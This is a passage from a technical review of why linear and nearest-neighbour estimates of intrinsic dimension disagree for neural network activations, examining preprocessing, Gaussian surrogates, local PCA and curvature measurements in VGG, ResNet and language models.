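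Both results follow from the geometry. In high dimensions, the squared distance between points i and j is roughly proportional to Sᵢ² + Sⱼ². Short vectors are therefore more likely to be neighbours, and every distance from point i contains the same term Sᵢ². For a long vector, this shared term brings the distance ratios closer to 1, which raises a distance-based estimate. The angles between its shorter neighbours, measured from the long vector, are also narrower than in any of the simulated balls. The Full method penalises this mismatch more heavily at higher candidate dimensions, where the simulated angles vary less, so its estimate is low.

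The linear dimension barely changes, because the random factor multiplies all 70 variances equally. Apart from sampling error, the participation ratio is 70 and the PC count at 90% is 63 for every σ. Dividing the participation ratio by the Full estimate of 22.8 would give a spurious gap of about 3, whereas dividing it by the estimate from distances alone gives about 1.

Huang and colleagues then normalised real images by subtracting each image's mean pixel value and dividing by its standard deviation. For photographs of koalas, the Full estimate rose from 25 to 72, and the Profiled estimate, which ignores the average angle, rose from 45 to 70. Estimates for handwritten digits hardly changed. The rise in the Profiled estimate probably does not come only from making the vectors equal in length, because the artificial data showed no such effect. Subtracting the mean also removes differences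 in brightness, and these differences can lower an estimate, as they did for the digits.

In the image classifiers that Huang and colleagues studied, the average angle rose from 45–50 degrees at the first pooling layer to 60–64 degrees at the output. Unequal vector lengths therefore probably cause the most distortion in the early layers and less near the end of VGG-16, where Ansuini and colleagues measured the gap of 11.

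### How preprocessing changes the gap

When outliers have lowered the linear estimate of dimension, standardising the activations or normalising their lengths usually widens the gap between the linear and nearest-neighbour estimates, because the linear estimate rises much more.

| Preprocessing | Cloud | Linear dimension | Nearest-neighbour estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centring | Large shared mean | Rises if PCA was uncentred | Unchanged | Wider or unchanged |
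| Standardising | One outlier dimension | Rises steeply | Rises slightly | Wider |
| Normalising length, or removing the longest vectors | A few very long vectors | Rises steeply | Hardly changes | Wider |
| Normalising length | Moderately unequal lengths | Hardly changes | Falls slightly from distances alone, rises in the Full version | Slightly wider from distances alone, narrower in the Full version |

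Length normalisation only partly corrects for an outlier dimension that varies in every vector. In the cloud with 100 coordinates, it reduces the outlier's share of the variance from 95% to about 76%. The number of principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance rises from 1 to about 60, but the participation ratio rises only from 1.1 to 1.7.

Standardising can also narrow the gap. Suppose a flat cloud has 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates whose variances follow a power law with α = 1.5. Standardising makes the variances equal and raises the nearest-neighbour estimate from about 40 to about 430. The gap then falls from 30 to about 9 at the 99% threshold, but rises from 1.2 to about 9 at 90%. Standardising gives a coordinate with almost no variance the same weight as any other, even if the network barely uses it.

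Normalising length is easier to justify for many language models, because they rescale each token's vector in much the same way before passing it to an attention or MLP block. Normalised vectors are therefore closer to what those blocks receive. However, the models usually also multiply each coordinate by a learned factor, which can strengthen or weaken an outlier dimension.

Both estimates need the same preprocessing, because otherwise the two numbers in the ratio describe different clouds. Ansuini and colleagues ran PCA on standardised coordinates but seem to have run TwoNN on the original activations. In the cloud with 100 coordinates, this combination would give a gap of 90/48, or 1.9, at the 90% threshold, whereas the gap is 0.02 when both estimates use the raw cloud. The mismatch is unlikely to explain the gap in VGG-16, because they got qualitatively similar results from PCA on the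 raw covariances.

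## Does the gap show that the manifold is curved?

Ansuini and colleagues concluded from the gap in VGG-16 that its activations lie on a curved manifold. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The nearest-neighbour estimate is close to the number of local dimensions.
2. The PC count reflects directions in which the cloud really spreads.
3. A set with few local dimensions that spreads in many directions must be curved.
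4. Therefore the cloud lies on a curved manifold.

"Curved" here means bent within the surrounding space. This differs from intrinsic curvature, which can be detected by measuring distances along the surface itself. A sheet of paper rolled into a tube has no intrinsic curvature, and neither does any one-dimensional curve. But a tube or a bent curve still spans more linear dimensions than it has local dimensions, so the argument concerns only bending, not intrinsic curvature.

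Ansuini and colleagues also note that the eigenvalues of their layers decrease smoothly, without a sharp drop, and call this an indication in itself that the manifolds are not linear. That doesn't follow, because a flat Gaussian cloud with a power-law spectrum has smoothly decreasing eigenvalues too.

### Objections to each step

The last hidden layer of VGG-16 may have far more local dimensions than the TwoNN estimate of 18. Schulte and Rügamer proved that dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next, and that it stays the same through any layer with a Lipschitz inverse, one that never squeezes two points together by more than a fixed factor. TwoNN estimates more than 100 dimensions in the middle of the network. If the true dimension there is at least that high and the later layers squeeze points together only by limited factors, the last hidden layer also has more than 100 dimensions,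 most of them too thin to detect from the sample.

VGG-16 may well lose dimensions as it processes an image, since both pooling and ReLU (which sets negative values to zero) discard information. Correcting for sample size also raises the estimate to only 22 or 23. A defender can therefore say that the cloud looks about 20-dimensional at the distance between neighbouring photographs, whatever its dimension at smaller distances.

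An estimate that stays about the same over a wide range of distances supports this reading. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025), the MLE gave similar values for every number of neighbours tried from 5 to 1,000, and agreed closely with TwoNN. The saddle-point formula predicts that the estimate for a flat Gaussian cloud with ten equal dimensions and 10,000 points would fall from 9.8 at the nearest neighbour to 7.6 at the thousandth. But the estimators in *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* exceeded the paper's limit of 50% average error on shapes of known dimension, and the paper drew no conclusions from its dimension measurements.

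The argument does not depend on the PC count's threshold, which can be criticised as arbitrary. A flat piece with 18 dimensions spans exactly 18 directions, so if the local dimension is exactly 18 and the cloud has any variance in a 19th direction, it cannot be a single flat piece. Even directions with little variance count, because trained networks normally add no noise.

A gap of 2 would therefore be as good a proof as a gap of 100. In *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (2025), networks trained to predict numbers produce features that lie close to a plane but follow a clearly curved path within it, and the gap is only about 2. The 100 flat patches described earlier have no curvature, yet their gap is about 100.

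The defence of the PC count conflicts with the defence of the nearest-neighbour estimate. Counting every weak direction is justified only if 18 is the exact local dimension, and Schulte and Rügamer's theorem gives reason to doubt that. If 18 is the dimension at the distance between neighbours, a flat cloud can have hundreds of further directions with too little variance to affect those distances much. A long-tailed spectrum is then again a possible explanation for the gap, and testing whether it is enough requires a comparison with flat clouds that have the same spectrum.

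A low-dimensional set with a large span must be curved if it is a single connected, smooth manifold. If such a manifold bends nowhere, the directions along it are the same at every point, so it lies in one flat space of its own dimension. But separate flat pieces can also have a large span together if they point in different directions. For images, these pieces may be connected, since one photograph can change gradually into another. The connections would have to bend, but the manifold would then be curved only where there are few points. Such connections are less plausible for text, where there is no meaningful path from one word to another.

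### The Gaussian surrogate

Ansuini and colleagues compared activations from the last hidden layer of VGG-16 with a flat Gaussian surrogate that had the same spectrum and number of points. They ran TwoNN on random subsamples of both. The estimate for the real activations was low and stable, while the estimate for the surrogate was much higher and grew with the number of points.

They describe the surrogate's estimate as two orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which would put it near 1,800. That seems to be a mistake. The dimension axis of their plot is marked only at 10 and 100, which suggests a value in the tens or low hundreds. Even for a Gaussian cloud with equal variances in all 4,096 directions, the saddle-point formula gives only about 430 with 10,000 points, or 24 times the real estimate. For the power-law spectrum that matched VGG-16's PC count earlier, it gives about 50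 with 500 points and 70 with 10,000, or 3 to 4 times the real estimate.

This control would be useful even if the two estimates differed by only a factor of 3. They would agree if the variance spectrum and the sample size were the whole explanation. They do not, so the real activations must have some structure that the covariance matrix does not capture.

That structure could be something other than curvature, because a Gaussian surrogate also removes clusters, replaces the real vector lengths with Gaussian ones, and fills in the zeros of sparse activations. The 100 flat patches would give the same result as VGG-16. The table shows rough estimates for the patches when they all cross at one point, so that all 1,000 directions have equal variance.

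| Number of points | TwoNN, flat patches | TwoNN, Gaussian surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 8 | about 180 |
| 10,000 | about 9 | about 207 |

The estimate for the patches is low and nearly stable, while the estimate for the surrogate is more than 20 times as large and grows with the sample size. This gap appears even though nothing in the original cloud is curved.

Clusters are a real possibility because the sample may have mixed image categories. The plot's sample-size axis is marked at 1,000 and 10,000, and ImageNet's largest categories have only about 1,300 training photographs each. If the photographs came evenly from all 1,000 categories, a subsample of 1,000 would have about one per category, and most neighbours would belong to different categories. An estimate that stayed level down to that size would be some evidence against tight, well-separated categories, but not against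 clusters of similar categories, such as dog breeds.

### More specific surrogates

A better surrogate would keep one of the features that the Gaussian version removes. To test for clusters, one could divide the activations into groups and replace each group with the same number of points drawn from a Gaussian with that group's mean and covariance. This surrogate keeps the clusters and the directions in which each one varies, but removes any bending inside them. If its TwoNN estimate matched the real one, flat clusters would be enough to explain the gap. If the real estimate were still clearly lower, the groups would have to contain finer structure, which could be curvature or smaller clusters.

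The groups should be fixed in advance, for example by image category or final word. With enough small groups, flat pieces can approximate any smooth surface, so a match would no longer count against curvature. Each group also needs many points. A group of 40 photographs has a covariance matrix with at most 39 non-zero eigenvalues, so its surrogate would have a low dimension just because the group is small.

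To test whether unequal vector lengths explain the low TwoNN value, one could draw points from the ordinary Gaussian surrogate and rescale each to the length of a randomly chosen real vector, measuring lengths from the mean of the cloud. This surrogate would probably still give a much higher estimate than the real cloud, because unequal lengths slightly raised estimates based on distances alone in Huang and colleagues' simulation. If it did not, the lengths would explain the low value. Rescaling weakens any direction that dominates the variance, so one would have to check that the surrogate's covariance still matched that of the real cloud and adjust it if necessary.

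Sparse activations need a surrogate that preserves which units are zero for each input. One could leave the zeros in place and, for each unit, shuffle the non-zero values among the inputs that activate it. This changes the covariance, so the linear dimension must be recomputed for the shuffled activations.

### Subsampling and untrained networks

A stable estimate is weak evidence on its own, because TwoNN's bias changes only with the logarithm of the sample size. Subsampling is a better test for clusters. Osman and colleagues' counting rule implies that once fewer than about three points per cluster remain, TwoNN has to compare points from different clusters, and the estimate should shift.

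The subsampling experiment on the adapted VGG-16 did not quite reach this range. Its 1,440 images showed 40 objects from 36 views each, and the smallest subsamples had 90 images. In a subsample of that size, each image has on average about two other views of the same object, and roughly a third of the images have fewer than two. For most images, both nearest neighbours could therefore still be views of the same object. In subsamples of 40 images or fewer, most images would have too few other views of their object for this to be possible.

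Ansuini and colleagues also compared trained networks with untrained ones, whose weights are random. Training barely changed how the PC count varied across the layers of VGG-16, but it raised the TwoNN estimate considerably in the middle layers and lowered it in the last hidden layer. In the untrained network, the TwoNN estimate stayed flat across the layers. They attribute this to each random layer acting roughly like a rotation, which preserves the low estimate of the input images.

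The PC count is therefore weak evidence of what the network has learned. If the explanation is right, the large gap in an untrained network comes mainly from the photographs, since a rotation cannot bend the data. Curvature could explain the change in the last hidden layer during training, but clusters would explain it equally well, because a network that learns to classify photographs reduces the distances between neighbours by drawing similar photographs together.

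The TwoNN estimate changed much more than the PC count, which is evidence against an explanation based only on the variance spectrum. This evidence is not decisive, because two spectra can reach 90% of the variance at the same component and still differ elsewhere.

### PCA in small neighbourhoods

PCA on the points inside a small ball can distinguish between several of the explanations. On a smooth surface, a point at distance r from the centre of the ball lies about ½κr² from the tangent plane at the centre, where κ is the curvature. The variance along the plane grows as r² and the variance due to bending grows as κ²r⁴, so the share due to bending shrinks in proportion to r² as the ball gets smaller. Halving the ball's radius should therefore divide this share by about four.

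So the linear dimension of a curved cloud falls towards the intrinsic dimension as the ball shrinks. For the closed curve with 50 frequencies, the participation ratio falls from 100 towards 1. The ratio also falls for flat patches, from 1,000 to 10 once the ball contains points from only one patch.

In a flat cloud with a long-tailed spectrum, by contrast, the participation ratio is higher in a small ball than in the whole cloud. The ball limits how far points can spread along the strongest directions but hardly affects the weak ones, so the variances become more equal. For the flat Gaussian cloud with α = 1.5 and 4,096 coordinates, a rough calculation gives a participation ratio of about 40 among the 100 nearest of 10,000 points, compared with 5.5 for the whole cloud. Whether the participation ratio rises or falls as the ball shrinks is therefore more informative than its local value.

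Comparing the directions found in different balls can distinguish a curved surface from flat pieces. On a curved surface the local planes turn gradually from one ball to the next, while on flat pieces they stay the same within a piece and change abruptly between pieces. *Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning* (2026) makes this kind of comparison on representations of places on Earth. It runs PCA on the 100 nearest neighbours of each of 10,000 probe points, computes a local participation ratio at each point, and measures the angles between local planes and the alignment of the strongest local direction with the strongest global one.

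Small neighbourhoods make sampling bias worse. Under Chun and colleagues' approximation, a true local participation ratio of 50 would be estimated as about 33 with 100 neighbours. Their corrected version removes most of this bias. It gave a much lower local dimension than TwoNN for recordings from the visual cortex of macaques, as it had for noisy synthetic data. They applied it to a language model only for the whole cloud of activations, so that result is not evidence about curvature.

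The neighbourhood size and the variance threshold also affect the local PC count. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) counts the principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance among the 1,200 nearest neighbours of a token's input vector. Changing the number of neighbours or the threshold changed the counts, but tokens with lower counts still belonged to clusters with a coherent meaning. So a local PC count from a single neighbourhood size cannot establish the local dimension.

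*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a very small departure from flatness. It runs PCA on the nearest neighbours of each activation vector and measures the share of the variance outside the leading directions. This share was on the order of 10⁻⁵ in all layers, and the paper concludes that a flat plane approximates the manifold well locally. But separate flat pieces would also leave very little variance outside the plane. So would a single outlier dimension that held nearly all the local variance. The share also depends on how many directions the plane includes, and k − 1 directions always capture all the variance of k neighbours.

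*The Local Dimension of Deep Manifold* (2017), an early study with a similar method, shows that the choice of neighbours matters even more. Zhang, Wu and colleagues passed thousands of slightly altered copies of a single photograph through VGG-19 and counted the significant singular values of the activations. In the first two fully connected layers, the singular values dropped by a factor of more than 100,000 before the 4,096th, so the copies spanned only part of the space. In the output layer, the copies spanned all 1,000 dimensions.

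TwoNN estimates for the output layers of such networks are often on the order of ten, but TwoNN compares different photographs. The copies with random noise in every pixel leave the set of natural photographs, so their singular values count every direction in which the network responds to a change in the pixels. The sharp drop may come from units that ReLU sets to zero for every copy, since the output layer has no ReLU and showed no drop.

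PCA within clusters would be easy to try on language models, because Osman and colleagues already have a suitable dataset of 10,000 passages that all end in the same noun. If its PC count were still many times its nearest-neighbour estimate, differences between final words could not be the main cause of the gap. If the two nearly agreed, curvature would not be needed to explain the gap.

### Measuring curvature directly

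Kaufman and Azencot (2023), in *Data Representations' Study of Latent Image Manifolds*, tested the curvature conjecture of Ansuini and colleagues by estimating curvature in 12 trained VGG and ResNet models. Curvature is harder to estimate than dimension because it depends on second derivatives, which can't be estimated reliably from real photographs because the photographs are too far apart. Kaufman and Azencot therefore made 1,024 near copies of each image to serve as neighbours, by decomposing the image into its singular components and removing every possible combination of the ten weakest.

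They passed the copies through the network and used TwoNN on the real data to choose the number d of local dimensions. At each layer, they found the d-dimensional plane that best fitted the copies around an image. In a layer of D units, that leaves D − d directions at right angles to the plane. For each of these they fitted a quadratic surface:

height above the plane ≈ gᵀx + ½·xᵀHx

where x is the position on the plane, g is the slope and H is a matrix of second derivatives. The eigenvalues of H are the principal curvatures, and Kaufman and Azencot averaged their absolute values over all the directions.

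In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, this average rose from 0.00016 at the input to 3.0 at the output. It rose steeply in the first block, stayed around 0.1 through most of the network, and rose steeply again in the last layer. The difference between the PC count at 90% and the TwoNN estimate, divided by the TwoNN estimate, showed no correlation with curvature across the layers. Near the input, this relative difference was large and the curvature was very small. Over the last three layers, the two tended to move in opposite directions.

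They present their results as confirmation that the representations are curved, but the missing correlation weakens the case for inferring curvature from the gap. It does not refute that inference for the whole activation cloud, because their neighbours come from a very restricted set. Each neighbour is a copy of the original image with some combination of the same ten components removed, so in pixel space the copies lie at the corners of a flat ten-dimensional box, and the curvature at the input is close to zero by construction. In later layers, the method measures how strongly the network bends this small box, which is only weak evidence of how the activations bend from one photograph to another.

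The average is also hard to compare between layers. Curvature is measured in units of one over length, so doubling all activations would halve it without changing their shape. Directions in which nothing bends also lower the average. The last pooling layer of ResNet-18 has 512 units and the network's output for CIFAR-10 has 10, so the average at the output includes far fewer such directions. This could account for part of the final rise, and would also fit their finding that the rise was smaller for CIFAR-100, where the output has 100 units.

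In untrained VGG networks, the measured curvature fell to almost zero in the last layers. Ansuini and colleagues still found a large gap in an untrained VGG-16. This suggests that a large gap can occur where the measured curvature is close to zero, though the two studies used different images and very different neighbourhoods.

ReLU networks such as VGG and ResNet raise a further difficulty because they are piecewise linear. They map a small enough flat patch to another flat patch, and bend larger patches only along creases. The curvature therefore depends on the size of the neighbourhood, as a nearest-neighbour estimate does.

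More recent methods do not yet settle the question for trained networks. *Characterizing Neural Manifolds' Properties and Curvatures using Normalizing Flows* (2025) fits a network with ten latent variables to the activity of populations of neurons and computes sectional and scalar curvature from the fitted map. These curvatures are intrinsic, so both can be zero for a set that bends through many linear directions, like the rolled sheet of paper. A low value would therefore not show that the cloud is flat.

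*The Geometric Wall* (2026) estimates the curvature of language model activations and points out that curvature, unlike intrinsic dimension, depends on how one measures distance. Its estimators use straight-line distance between activation vectors. One could also measure distance by how much a change in the activations affects later layers, which would give different curvatures. Rescaling the coordinates has a more limited effect, since it can turn a circle into an ellipse but not into a straight line.

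### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the main cause of the low nearest-neighbour estimate. The predictions for subsampling and small balls assume that the initial sample has enough points to resolve the structure. The last row gives the available results for VGG-16, which are consistent with either a curved manifold or flat pieces smaller than an image category.

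| Explanation | TwoNN on the Gaussian surrogate | TwoNN on smaller subsamples | Participation ratio in smaller balls | Gap within clusters | Bending within a small neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One curved manifold | Much higher than the real estimate | Level, then rises when neighbours are too far apart to follow the bends | Falls, and local planes turn gradually | Remains | Yes |
| Flat pieces in different directions | Much higher | Level, then rises when pieces run out of points | Falls, and local planes change abruptly | Disappears | None |
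| TwoNN bias in a flat cloud with equal variances | Same | Falls slowly | About the same | No clusters to separate | None |
| Flat cloud with a long-tailed spectrum | Same | Falls slowly | Rises | No clusters to separate | None |
| Gaussian cloud with an outlier dimension | Same | Falls slowly | Rises | No clusters to separate | None |
| Flat cloud with unequal vector lengths | Similar or slightly lower | Falls slowly | About the same | No clusters to separate | None |
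| **Results for VGG-16** | Much higher | Level | Unknown | Gap of 11, apparently within one category | Small but above zero in versions trained on CIFAR |
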